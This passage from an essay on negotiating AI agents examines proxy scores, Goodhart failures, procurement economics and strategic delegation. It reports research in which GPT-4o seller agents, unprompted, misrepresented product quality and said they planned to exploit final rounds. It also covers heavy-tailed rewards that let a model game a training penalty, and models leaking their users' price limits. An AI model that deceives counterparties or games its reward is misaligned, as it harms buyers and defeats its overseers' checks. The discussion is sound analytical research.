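El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective an agent can be before further selection may backfire. If errors have thick tails and the overall correlation between score and true value is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. An agent that picks one offer out of 1,000 is selecting the top 0.1%. But if true values have a thicker tail than errors do, the score becomes an excellent guide among the top options, as it might for an agent searching house clearances for the occasional valuable painting.

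Most of these results assume that errors are independent of true value, and in a market they may not be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse options have heavier-tailed errors. Selecting on the score then leads to unlimited losses, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. Something similar could happen to a buyer if all sellers described their goods accurately on average, while sellers of the worst goods occasionally exaggerated enormously. But Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the outcome stays benign even when value and error are correlated, provided both are normally distributed and value varies more than error.

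Heavy tails could also defeat a common training safeguard, penalising a model for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with almost no penalty. It does this by behaving as before nearly all the time and very rarely doing something that gets an enormous score. A buyer agent would, for example, make 999 ordinary deals and then one whose score far exceeds its value to the buyer.

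Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly appeared light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. Scores for purchases could behave differently. A score based on price also has a limit, because the seller won't go below a reservation price, so results about scores that rise without limit apply only loosely. A buyer mainly needs to know whether the agent could encounter scoring errors much larger than the real differences between deals.

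### Terms left out of the score

The errors in the chair example were accidental, but when a score omits a term, the agent can create an error by trading that term away.

Suppose a chair maker can afford to give the firm $100 per chair, either as a price cut or as spending on durability. Each dollar off the price is worth $1 to the firm. Spending *q* dollars on durability is worth 12√*q* dollars to the firm, so the first few dollars add the most value. The maker's opening offer puts all $100 into durability.

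| Price cut | Spending on durability | True value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $120 |
| $64 | $36 | $136 |
| $91 | $9 | $127 |
| $100 | $0 | $100 |

An agent that scores offers only on price will push for the full $100 price cut. The firm gains from the first $64 of the cut but loses so much from the rest that it ends up worse off than with the opening offer.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how general this pattern is. In their model, true value rises with each of several attributes. The attributes compete for shared resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The score rises with the attributes it counts but leaves out at least one. The agent keeps raising the score until it reaches its maximum.

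Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the score includes.

Under their main theorem, maximising a fixed, incomplete score will eventually push true value to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete score if and only if the problem meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, compactness means that going too far in any direction leads to something either undesirable or impossible with the available resources. Diminishing returns, along with some technical assumptions, are one way to satisfy this condition. Returns diminish when another unit of resources does less good the more of an attribute there already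 is, until it does almost none.

A negotiation meets some of these assumptions better than others. Buyers often leave things out of the score, and price and quality compete for the seller's money, but they need not compete until the seller reaches its limit. The car dealer who would accept $34,900 can come down to that price from $35,600 without changing anything else about the deal. Some omitted terms, such as the colour of a car in stock, may not compete with price at all, and the agent has no reason to make those worse.

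The agent in the model also changes the attributes directly and continues until it reaches the highest possible score. A buyer agent can only make proposals, which the seller may refuse, and a deadline may end the talks before the agent reaches that score. Whether the chairs become flimsier depends partly on the chair maker, who may have a reputation to protect.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth makes two objections to the theorem. The first is that an omitted attribute may not be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. If the firm's order specifies a standard that costs the maker at least $25 per chair, the agent can win a price cut of only $75, and the deal is worth $135 to the firm. The second is that compactness rules out any true value with a lower limit. Most purchases probably have such a limit, since a buyer can lose only what she paid plus whatever harm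 the product does. Unlimited losses therefore describe an ordinary purchase poorly, though the agent could still drive omitted terms to their lowest level.

Neth proposes two other conditions that don't require unlimited losses. "Minimal Balance" holds if every best outcome keeps at least one omitted attribute above its lowest level. Maximising the score then fails to produce a best outcome. "Actual Balance" holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its lowest level, and any outcome with that attribute at its lowest would be worse than the present one. Maximising the score then leaves the buyer worse off than before.

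The chair purchase meets both conditions without the durability standard. With the standard, it meets only Minimal Balance, because $135 is less than the best possible $136 but more than the original $120.

Actual Balance also gives buyers a practical test. The car buyer already had a deal with a surplus of $900, and the longest wait on offer was ten weeks. Even at $34,300, the dealer's reservation price for the late car, her surplus would have been only $200, so no discount the dealer was willing to give could have made the wait worthwhile.

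### When an imperfect score is good enough

Improving a score takes time and money, and isn't always worth it. Neth compares the cost of finding and using the true value with the "ideal proxy loss", which is how much worse the outcome is when the agent maximises the score instead of the true value. With the durability standard in place, this loss is only $1 per chair. If measuring durability properly would cost $5 per chair, the firm should let its agent bargain on price. Without the standard, the loss is $36 per chair, so the measurement is well worth paying for.

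An error in the score also harms the buyer only if it changes what the agent chooses. An agent that underestimates how much its buyer dislikes the ten-week wait may still refuse the dealer's $500 discount.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often imperfect scores do harm in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent must cross. They gave the agents scores that mixed the true goal with a random one in varying proportions, then gradually increased the optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, performance on the true goal improved at first and later declined, an effect the researchers call "common (albeit not universal)". According to their explanation, the agent's behaviour can jump to a different solution once the gap between score and goal passes a critical threshold. The 19.3% figure depends on how they built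 the scores, so it doesn't predict how often buyers' scores will fail. The results do show that an agent can often optimise an imperfect score fully without this kind of decline.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most reported cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that developers can typically fix the objective. They are much more worried about extremely capable systems. Under the conditions of their model, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes causes a catastrophe, while an agent whose capability is limited to the right degree produces valuable results. A buyer agent that can only negotiate a chair contract can do much less damage, but in the chair example too, optimisation helps at first and then does harm as it continues.

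Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because better outcomes require narrow conditions that real systems are unlikely to meet. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers need to limit optimisation on principle.

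The claim about the default seems too strong for most purchases, because a buyer can set minimum standards for the terms she knows about, and the agent can bargain only over what the seller has to offer. The claim about the breaking point is harder to answer. As the chair maker's price cut grows from $0 to $100, the agent's score improves steadily, with no change at $64, where the firm starts to lose. The firm could stop the agent there or revise the score, but only if it had some other way of knowing what the chairs were worth.

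## How sellers respond to what the score leaves out

In a negotiation, the harm from adversarial Goodhart failure depends on how the seller funds a better offer. The seller can lower its price by taking less profit or by putting less into the product, and an agent that scores only price will accept either.

### Where a price cut comes from

Suppose a building firm is buying cordless drills. A drill's quality *q*, meaning how well its motor and battery last, runs from 0 to 1. A drill is worth 100 + 60*q* dollars to the firm and costs the maker 50 + 30*q* dollars to produce. The maker needs a margin of at least $10 per drill. It first offers a drill of quality 1 for $110.

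| Price | Quality | Maker's cost | Maker's margin | True value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 1 | $80 | $30 | $50 |
| $90 | 1 | $80 | $10 | $70 |
| $75 | 0.5 | $65 | $10 | $55 |
| $60 | 0 | $50 | $10 | $40 |

The first $20 off the price comes out of the maker's margin, and the firm gains all of it. At $90 the maker has reached its reservation price for a drill of full quality, so it has to save a dollar on production for every further dollar it takes off the price. Each dollar saved lowers quality by 1/30 and makes the drill worth $2 less to the firm. By the time the agent reaches $60, the lowest price the maker can offer, the firm is $30 worse off than it was at $90 and $10 worse off than if the agent had accepted the opening offer.

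The drill's value minus its cost, 50 + 30*q*, is the total gain that the firm and the maker share. As the agent pushes the price down from $110 to $90, the total stays at $80 and the firm gets more of it. As the price falls further, to $60, the total shrinks to $50. The maker still gains $10, so the firm bears the whole loss.

A timid agent could serve this firm better than a skilled one. If it settled for $95, the deal would be worth $65 to the firm, $25 more than the deal at the lowest possible price.

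### When stripping quality hurts the buyer

Let *V*(*q*) be what the product is worth to the buyer, *C*(*q*) what it costs the seller, and *m* the smallest margin the seller will accept. Once the agent has pushed the seller down to that margin, the price is *C*(*q*) + *m*, and the buyer's true value is

*v* = *V*(*q*) − *C*(*q*) − *m*

A slightly lower quality reduces *V* by *V*′(*q*) per unit and reduces the price by *C*′(*q*) per unit. Pushing the price down further therefore causes drift when

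*V*′(*q*) > *C*′(*q*)

or, in words, when extra quality is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. For the drill, the two figures are $60 and $30.

Stripping quality helps the buyer when the price falls by more than the quality was worth to them. Suppose the firm's drills usually go missing long before they wear out, so full quality is worth only $20 to it. The deal at $90 then has a true value of 100 + 20 − 90 = $30, and the deal at $60 has a true value of $40. An agent that compares deals only on price ends up with the drill the firm would have chosen. Plenty of ordinary haggling probably works this way, by removing extras the buyer never wanted.

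One negotiation can pass through both situations. The chair maker in the previous section moved from one to the other at a price cut of $64, where *V*′ and *C*′ were equal.

The drill maker in the table is also rather generous, because it gives up its margin before it lowers the drill's quality. A maker that kept its $30 margin and lowered quality to cover every price cut would hurt the firm from the first dollar. At a price of $80, quality would be 0 and the deal would be worth only $20 to the firm.

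If the maker knew from the start that the agent ignored quality, it could hurt the firm even more by offering the worst drill for $110. The maker would earn $60, and the firm would lose $10. Harder bargaining would then help the firm, because quality could fall no further and each dollar off the price would save it a dollar. All the damage would come from what the score omits rather than from the pressure on price. A real seller's behavior will depend on whether it can alter the product for one customer, what it would lose if the customer found out, and how much it knows about the score.

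### Features that cost little and do nothing

A buyer might try to avoid this problem by scoring functionality. Suppose the agent accepts a price of $90 and asks for as many listed features as possible. The maker can add features that are useless to the firm, such as a phone app, a built-in spirit level or a second light, at a cost of $3 each. Because the maker is already at its minimum margin, it offsets the cost of each feature by reducing quality by 0.1, which lowers the drill's value to the firm by $6. With ten added features, the product page looks impressive, but quality has fallen to 0 and the drill's true value to the firm has fallen from $70 to $10.

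This loss is twice the $30 loss from haggling over price, because a price cut at least leaves the money with the firm. In general, the agent moves a dollar of the seller's spending from something the score omits to something it counts. If that dollar produced *a* dollars of value for the buyer before the move and *b* dollars after, true value changes by *b* − *a*. For the drill's quality, *a* is 2, while *b* is 1 for a price cut and 0 for a useless feature.

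### Rewarding what is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a similar problem in employment, where a worker divides attention among several tasks. The worker's pay is β + α*x*, where β is a fixed wage, *x* is measured performance and α is the reward for each unit of it. In the main version of the model, the worker's burden of effort depends only on total attention, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. For example, if an employer can count a factory worker's output but can't easily judge its quality, paying by the piece may lead the worker to make more goods of lower quality.

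Holmstrom and Milgrom's example from public debate was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the opponents could be right. The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the rewards should be for anything that competes with it, and sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage even when there is a good measure of output. They also cite work by Farrell and Shapiro, in which a contract that fixes the price can be worse than no contract because it weakens the seller's reason to supply quality.

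The drill maker is in a similar position, except that it divides money instead of attention. The model suggests that a buyer should press less hard on price when quality is difficult to check. It doesn't suggest accepting the opening offer, because the agent can win the maker's spare margin without reducing the drill's quality.

### Choosing the cheapest seller

Pressure on price can also lower quality even when no seller changes its product. Better drills usually cost more to make, so the maker of the worst drill can usually afford to bid lowest. *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (Manelli and Vincent, 1992) analysed purchases in which each seller knows the quality of its goods but the buyer does not. It concluded that awarding the contract to the lowest bidder typically gets the buyer the lowest-quality object.

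That isn't always a bad bargain, because competition also lowers the price. Suppose three makers each have a drill of fixed quality *q*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a reservation price of 60 + 30*q* dollars. In an auction where the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, each maker does best to bid its reservation price. On average, the winner's drill has a quality of 0.25 and the next maker's has a quality of 0.5, so the average price is $75. The firm could instead skip the auction and offer $90 to the first maker it calls. Any maker would accept, so the average quality would be 0.5.

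| Worth of full quality to the firm | Average true value, auction | Average true value, fixed offer of $90 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $35 | $30 |
| $60 | $40 | $40 |
| $90 | $47.50 | $55 |

Full quality costs a maker $30, and the fixed offer is better only if it is worth more than twice that to the firm. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, gives the general expression behind this result. In Zhang's model, *q* stands for both the seller's quality and its cost, *v*(*q*) is the good's value to the buyer, and the buyer's net gain from a seller of type *q* is

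*g*(*q*) = *v*(*q*) − *q* − *F*(*q*)/*f*(*q*)

Here *F*(*q*) is the share of sellers with quality below *q*, and *f*(*q*) is the density of sellers at *q*. The last term is the extra profit the buyer must leave to sellers because they know their costs and the buyer doesn't. If qualities are spread evenly, this term equals *q*, so *g*(*q*) is *v*(*q*) − 2*q*. The buyer gains from letting sellers undercut one another where *g* falls as quality rises, but where *g* rises, undercutting gives the contract to a lower-quality seller even though the buyer would gain more from a higher-quality one.

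Manelli and Vincent (1995) report in *Econometrica* that the best procedure is often to put the sellers in order and make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer until one accepts. Zhang finds that a mixture can do better. The buyer holds an auction but bans bids in the ranges where competition would most harm quality. Sellers who would have bid in a banned range move up to the next permitted price, and a random draw breaks any tie. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023) worked out a special case in which a single price floor is enough.

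These results are for auctions and assume that sellers can't change their quality. But an agent that bargains with several sellers at once and buys from the cheapest is running something much like an auction, so it is reasonable to expect the same bias towards low-quality sellers.

When the buyer can observe quality, the obvious alternative is to score it. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, studied government purchases in which firms bid on both price and quality and a scoring rule picks the winner. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, later showed that such auctions serve the buyer better than price-only auctions with a minimum quality standard. Their companion paper, *Procurement when Price and Quality Matter*, compared scoring auctions with bargaining and found that scoring auctions captured much of what the best possible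 procedure could add for the buyer, while bargaining did less well.

The scoring rule that Che found best for the buyer gives quality less weight than the buyer's own preferences would, because a buyer who pays generously for quality leaves larger profits to the firms that can produce it cheaply. A score that differs from the buyer's true preferences is therefore not always a mistake, if the buyer chose the difference deliberately and can commit to it.

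### Public contracts awarded on price

Governments buy so much through price competition that economists can observe what happens after the award. In January 2003, after prosecutors accused about 95 firms of forming eight cartels, the city of Turin changed how it awarded public works. Its old auctions automatically rejected the lowest bids as unreliable, and the new ones gave the contract to the lowest credible bid. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2014) compared Turin's contracts, mostly for simple roadworks, with those of similar Italian authorities that kept the old system.

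In the version that Decarolis circulated in 2013, the winning discount rose by 12 to 14% of the reserve price (the most the city was willing to pay), or about €180,000 per auction. But extra payments after the award rose by 4 to 7% of the reserve price, which cancelled between a third and a half of the saving. (The paper's abstract gives the share as "at least half".) Delays also grew by 19 to 39% of the contractual completion time.

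Decarolis had no direct measure of quality, so the contractors in these figures may not have done poorer work. Many of them seem to have won with a low price and then negotiated a higher one, which is another way to recover a discount through something that didn't count in the award. Cartels had rigged the auctions that produced the old prices, so some of the saving may reflect the end of collusion.

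The surrounding county made the same change two months later, with smaller effects. Discounts rose by about 8%, and overruns and delays grew about a third as much as the city's, too little to distinguish from chance. The county took 35 to 59 days longer to award a contract than before, compared with 24 to 34 days longer for the city. Decarolis treats the time taken to award a contract as a rough measure of how closely officials checked the bids. Closer checking may explain both the smaller discounts and the better performance, but with only two authorities it's hard to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

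A much larger sample comes from the US Department of Defense, which must advertise contracts online if it expects them to exceed $25,000. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) uses this threshold to study about 86,000 contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. Officials nearly always chose the lowest technically acceptable bid. Advertising a contract raised the number of bids by about 60% and lowered the price by 6%, but it also raised the probability of a cost overrun by 7% and of a delay by 8%.

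Most of the deterioration came from a change in which firms won. Individual firms didn't do noticeably worse when they faced more competition, which fits Manelli and Vincent's account better than the story of the drill maker. The harm was concentrated in services and complex purchases. For products the buyer could fully specify, Carril and colleagues estimate that the cheapest policy is to advertise nearly every contract. An agent that bargains on price alone is probably much safer buying printer paper than building repairs.

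Sellers also respond when a buyer adds something to the score. A large Italian utility that had awarded contracts on price alone announced that it would also count ratings of suppliers' past performance. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) reports that suppliers went from meeting 25% of the audited standards to meeting 90%. Another account of the experiment, *Contractors' Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, gives a final figure of 80% across 136 standards and reports no significant overall change in price. Suppliers improved on every standard, and they improved most on those with the largest weights in the new score. The utility had apparently been getting poor work in part because its awards gave suppliers no reason to do better.

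### Seller agents that misstate quality

Software can now act for sellers too. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online market in which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, ran both the sellers and the buyers. Each round, sellers privately chose whether to produce high or low quality and which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings but learned the true quality only after paying.

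At the platform's fixed prices, an honest seller earned $4 on a high-quality item and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller who passed off a low-quality item as high-quality earned $6, and the buyer lost $4. Nobody told the sellers to deceive anyone, but over five runs they misrepresented the goods in an average of 45.8 sales per run, about 13% of the total. When researchers asked the sellers about their plans beforehand, all of them said they intended to take advantage of the final rounds, when bad ratings would no longer matter.

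In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a "warrant", a deposit that they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. The deposit on a high-quality item was $8, so a seller who lied and lost a challenge lost $2 overall.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of misrepresented goods | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
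| Total benefit to buyers | 776 | 1,485 |
| Total profit of sellers | $1,234 | $1,625 |

Sellers also gained from the warrants, because buyers bought more. The researchers then sent the sellers messages describing various kinds of financial trouble. With warrants, misrepresented sales stayed at or near zero when the messages described higher platform fees or debt. When the messages described a price war, misrepresented sales averaged 8.0 per run, little better than the 9.8 without warrants. Lei and colleagues conclude that warrants are weakest when sellers' margins are under pressure, which is also when the drill maker began to cut quality. The result is suggestive at best, because the number of misrepresented sales varied widely across the five runs and actual prices never changed.

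The experiment shows that this kind of harm can occur without pressure on price. The sellers cheated at fixed prices because the researchers had set payoffs that rewarded cheating. Because of that setup, and because GPT-4o is an old model, the 13% figure is weak evidence of how often today's seller agents would mislead a real customer.

### Seller agents trained to extract surplus

Developers can also train a seller agent directly on profit. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, did this with an open-weight language model of 30 billion parameters, fairly small by current standards. It negotiated with three buyers in separate conversations and could send seven messages in total. The buyers' budgets were hidden, and the buyers were themselves agents that had learned through training to defend their surplus. After each deal the seller received a reward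 of

(price − cost) / (list price − cost)

capped at 1. It received nothing if there was no deal, and a penalty of −1 if it offered to sell below cost or broke another rule.

The researchers trained the seller on 802 real products and tested it on 128 others. Before training, it captured 4.8% of the gap between cost and list price on the deals it closed. Afterward, it captured 70.0%. GPT-5.1, a much larger model from late 2025, captured 18.1% with high reasoning effort. Training also raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 35.5% to 82.8%.

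The model first stopped selling below cost, then learned to close more deals, and only later learned to hold out for a high price. In one test, the product was a stroller accessory that cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The untrained model spoke to one of the three buyers and accepted $19.00. The trained model quoted the list price to all three, waited to see who would raise their offer, and sold to that buyer for $32.50. In the main test, 99.5% of its deals went to the buyer with the largest budget.

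Part of this advantage came from the test conditions, which hid the buyers' budgets especially well at the start. In a second test with five buyers and more revealing opening offers, the trained seller captured 77.0% and GPT-5.1 captured 42.1%, but the trained seller closed fewer deals, 70.7% against 95.1%. Even so, a buyer using a general-purpose model may soon face sellers with much more specialized training.

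In a related experiment, *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the seller a choice of what to sell. They trained the same base model to offer three similar products to three buyers, using a dataset of 6,500 products. Training raised the model's share of the total available margin from 18.4% to 42.5%, slightly above the 39.2% captured by the best competitor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The reward counted only profit, but the model learned to work out which buyer would pay most for each product. It offered 84% of the most profitable pairings at some point in the conversation, up from 55% before training.

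In one negotiation over video recorders, all three buyers opened with bids on the cheapest model, which could earn the seller at most $13.92 at list price. The seller steered the first buyer towards two more expensive recorders and sold one for $140, a profit of about $84. The buyer valued that recorder at $147.60 and so gained $7.60, but could have gained no more than $3.59 on the cheapest one. A buyer agent that looked only for the lowest price would have refused the better deal.

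The buyers in both experiments knew exactly what each product was worth to them, which real buyers often don't. The sellers couldn't misstate or change quality, so they could profit only by raising prices and choosing whom to sell to. But their training reward was price minus cost, so cutting cost by a dollar would raise it as much as charging a dollar more. A seller trained the same way but with control over the product would have an incentive to cut quality to save money, as the drill maker did, if the buyer agents it trained against didn't check quality. This prediction follows from the reward but still needs an experimental test.

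## When a distorted objective serves the buyer

A distorted score can help a buyer, as Che's scoring rule for government purchases shows. A buyer can also gain by sending an agent that values the deal less than she does, because the seller has to accept a lower price to reach a deal with that agent.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) made this argument about human negotiators in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller is unlikely to believe him if he just says so. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather take $16,000 than keep the house,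 the buyer gets it for $16,000 and owes nothing on the bet.

An agent can hold a buyer to a maximum price, as the bet does. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its representative to pay at most $16,000, and the board can't meet again for several months. The representative gets a better price than the directors might have got themselves, because the directors could have agreed to pay more.

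### Telling the agent a lower value

A buyer can also gain without any public commitment if the seller mistakes the agent's limit for the buyer's own. Suppose a firm buys used monitors from many sellers, and each monitor is worth $100 to it. A seller's cost, which is also its reservation price, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The firm tells its agent that a monitor is worth *s* dollars. If *s* is higher than the seller's cost, the two sides settle on the price midway between the two. Otherwise there is no deal.

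The agent makes a deal with *s*% of sellers. Their costs average *s*/2, so the average price is 0.75*s*, and the firm's expected gain per seller is

(*s*/100) × (100 − 0.75*s*) = *s* − 0.0075*s*²

| Value told to the agent | Deals made | Average price | Firm's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100% | $75 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| $66.67 | 67% | $50 | $33.30 | $11.10 |
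| $33.33 | 33% | $25 | $25.00 | $2.80 |

Understating the value by a third loses the firm a third of its deals but raises its expected gain from $25 to $33.30. Each dollar off *s* saves the firm 50 cents on every deal that still goes through, but it also loses the sellers whose costs were just below *s*. The first deals lost are worth little, since a seller with a cost of $99 would have charged $99.50, leaving the firm a gain of 50 cents. When *s* reaches $66.67, each additional lost deal would have been worth $33.33 to the firm, and the losses from further reductions begin to outweigh the savings. If *s* falls below $33.33, the firm would do better to tell its agent the true value.

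The best figure to give the agent depends on sellers' costs, and a firm that misjudges those costs can do worse by understating than by being honest. If costs actually run from $60 to $100, an agent told $66.67 makes a deal with only one seller in six. The firm's expected gain is then $5.80, compared with $10 from an honest instruction and $13.30 from the best instruction, $86.67.

At the other extreme, a firm that knew each seller's cost could claim to value a monitor at a few cents more than that cost, and so buy every monitor for almost the lowest price its seller would accept. The forum post *Lying in negotiations* gives a general version of this result. A party that knows an honest counterpart's preferences, and can lie about its own, can choose its favourite among all the outcomes it could produce by claiming different preferences.

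### Claiming to be less cautious

A buyer can misstate its utility function as well as its price limit. In 1979 the economists Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian studied two parties who report their utility functions and then divide a single good by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the largest product of the two reported utilities.

Suppose a buyer and a seller have $100 of surplus to divide. The seller cares only about the expected amount of money. The buyer is risk-averse, with utility √*x* for a share of *x* dollars, so a certain $25 is as good to her as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If both report their preferences honestly, the Nash bargaining solution maximises √*x* × (100 − *x*) and gives her $33.33. If she claims to care only about expected money too, the solution maximises *x* × (100 − *x*) and gives her $50. A risk-averse buyer therefore gains from an agent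 that negotiates as if she were less risk-averse than she is.

Crawford and Varian found that when nobody can claim to enjoy risk, each party does best by claiming the least risk aversion allowed, whatever the other does, and they divide the good equally. In *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, Gómez (2003) removed that restriction and let a coin toss decide when the two claims were too greedy to allow a compromise. Many outcomes are then stable. In the example, these include any split that gives the buyer between $25 and $50, and whichever side can commit to its claim first chooses among them.

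When the parties are dividing several goods, they can also misstate which ones they want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that one possible result is roughly the division they would reach by buying the goods at market prices with equal budgets. Each party can therefore still get the goods it values most even when both lie, although other equilibria exist and economists have not fully described them.

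### When sellers misstate their costs

Sellers can also misstate their costs to their agents. Suppose each seller tells its agent a cost a third of the way from its real cost to $100, so that a seller with a cost of $40 claims $60. The expected gains per seller are then as follows.

| | Sellers honest | Sellers overstate costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tells its agent $100** | Firm $25.00, seller $25.00 | Firm $16.70, seller $33.30 |
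| **Firm tells its agent $66.67** | Firm $33.30, seller $11.10 | Firm $20.80, seller $16.70 |

Each side gains by misstating its figure, whatever the other side does. But when both do it, half the deals fall through and both end up worse off than if both had been honest. The firm can recover a little by raising its figure to $77.78, but its gain is then $22.20, still less than $25. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes the same problem, in which buyers and sellers would jointly do best by stating their real reservation prices, but each has a reason not to.

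Learning software can lead its users into this trap as well. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyzed two firms whose agents repeatedly decide how much to produce. If one firm tells its agent that production costs are lower than they are, the agent produces more and the rival's agent learns to produce less. The firm's profit rises by 12.5%, from 1/36 to 1/32 in the paper's units. If both firms choose their lies in this way, each earns 1/50, or 28% less than with honest reports. Each agent learns the best response to its rival's behavior but doesn't consider how its own behavior will change the rival's. The user can consider this, and so can profit by lying even to an agent that works well.

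A user can also profit by overstating the item's value to their agent. In the companion paper, *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), learning agents bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. When one agent's value was 1 and the other's was 0.5, the agent with the higher value won nearly every time, at an average price of about 0.27. A user who valued the item at 0.4 could therefore gain by telling their agent it was worth 1.

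Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found a similar reversal among companies with human managers. Owners do best to pay managers more for extra output than it earns the company when companies compete on quantity, and less when they compete on price. A buyer who wants to distort an agent's score needs to know how the other side will react, because a rule that works in one market may backfire in another.

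### When the seller can see the instruction

Understating the firm's value matters even more if sellers can see *s*, because they no longer need to reveal anything about their costs. Every seller with a cost below *s* can ask for *s*. The firm then gains 100 − *s* on each deal, or *s*(100 − *s*)/100 per seller on average. An honest instruction of $100 now earns the firm nothing, while $66.67 earns it about $22.20. The best instruction is $50, which earns $25 but loses half the deals.

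This works only if sellers believe that the instruction is final. A seller who knows that the monitors are really worth $100, and that the firm can rewrite a prompt in seconds, might refuse $50 and wait. *Commitments with Third Parties* shows that if the principal, the agent and the opponent can all keep talking after the principal hires the agent, the principal never does better than by bargaining alone. To gain, the principal must be able to cut off contact with the agent, or cut the agent off from the opponent. So an approval step like Maersk's would probably reduce a buyer's bargaining power somewhat.

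Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because a seller who expects understatement won't take the agent's limit at face value. Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that a contract the opponent can't see has no commitment effect on equilibrium outcomes if two conditions hold: everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, terms written only to motivate the agent or share risk may also happen to commit it.

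Sellers may also work out the limit from the agent's behavior. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations in which a buyer's offers rose towards a private budget by a fixed formula. Prediction programs that saw the offers and their timing estimated the budget to within 5% of the possible range in 82 to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for a simple guess. Adding random noise to the offers reduced the programs' success rate to between 33 and 40%, but it also reduced the share of successful negotiations from 97.0% to 90.4%. The programs in that comparison had trained only on offers without noise, so a program trained on noisy offers might do better.

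Language models sometimes tell the other side their user's limit. In *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), 17 open-weight models negotiated for a simulated user and disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu measured the resulting loss with a simple rule-based agent, which normally captured 70% of the surplus it could have won. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced that share to zero. However, Liu had programmed the counterpart to offer exactly the disclosed limit, and many language models fail to exploit such information.

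An understated limit partly protects the buyer from leaks, because the seller learns the agent's limit rather than the buyer's. If the firm's agent reveals that it can pay $50, the firm still gains $50 by buying the monitor at that price.

### Do agents get better terms in practice?

Experiments with people only partly support the theory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it, with rejection leaving both with nothing. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers kept more when they acted through a delegate. Responders who used a delegate that the proposer couldn't observe got less, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tough offers. By contrast, in *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) found that hired agents made significantly higher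 offers than principals did themselves. They attribute the difference partly to the responder's power to reject and to how principals paid their agents.

Delegation can also waste value. Schotter et al. (2000) found in *Bargaining through agents* that bargaining became substantially less efficient when agents replaced principals. People also don't always choose to give their agents a distorted objective. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners could add a sales bonus to a manager's contract but rarely did, although Fershtman and Judd's theory recommends it for companies that compete on quantity. Leaving it out was the right choice because rival managers didn't give way as the theory predicted.

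In the closest test on language models, Liang and Xu varied what a buyer's agent was told about the buyer's patience. The buyer's real discount factor was always 0.9, but the agent was told 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, where a lower figure means less patience. The seller always knew which figure the agent had. The true figure worked best in 20 of 36 combinations of model, demand level and opening side. On average, though, five of the nine models earned the buyer more when told a figure below 0.9. For seller agents with the same real discount factor, the true figure was best on average for all nine models.

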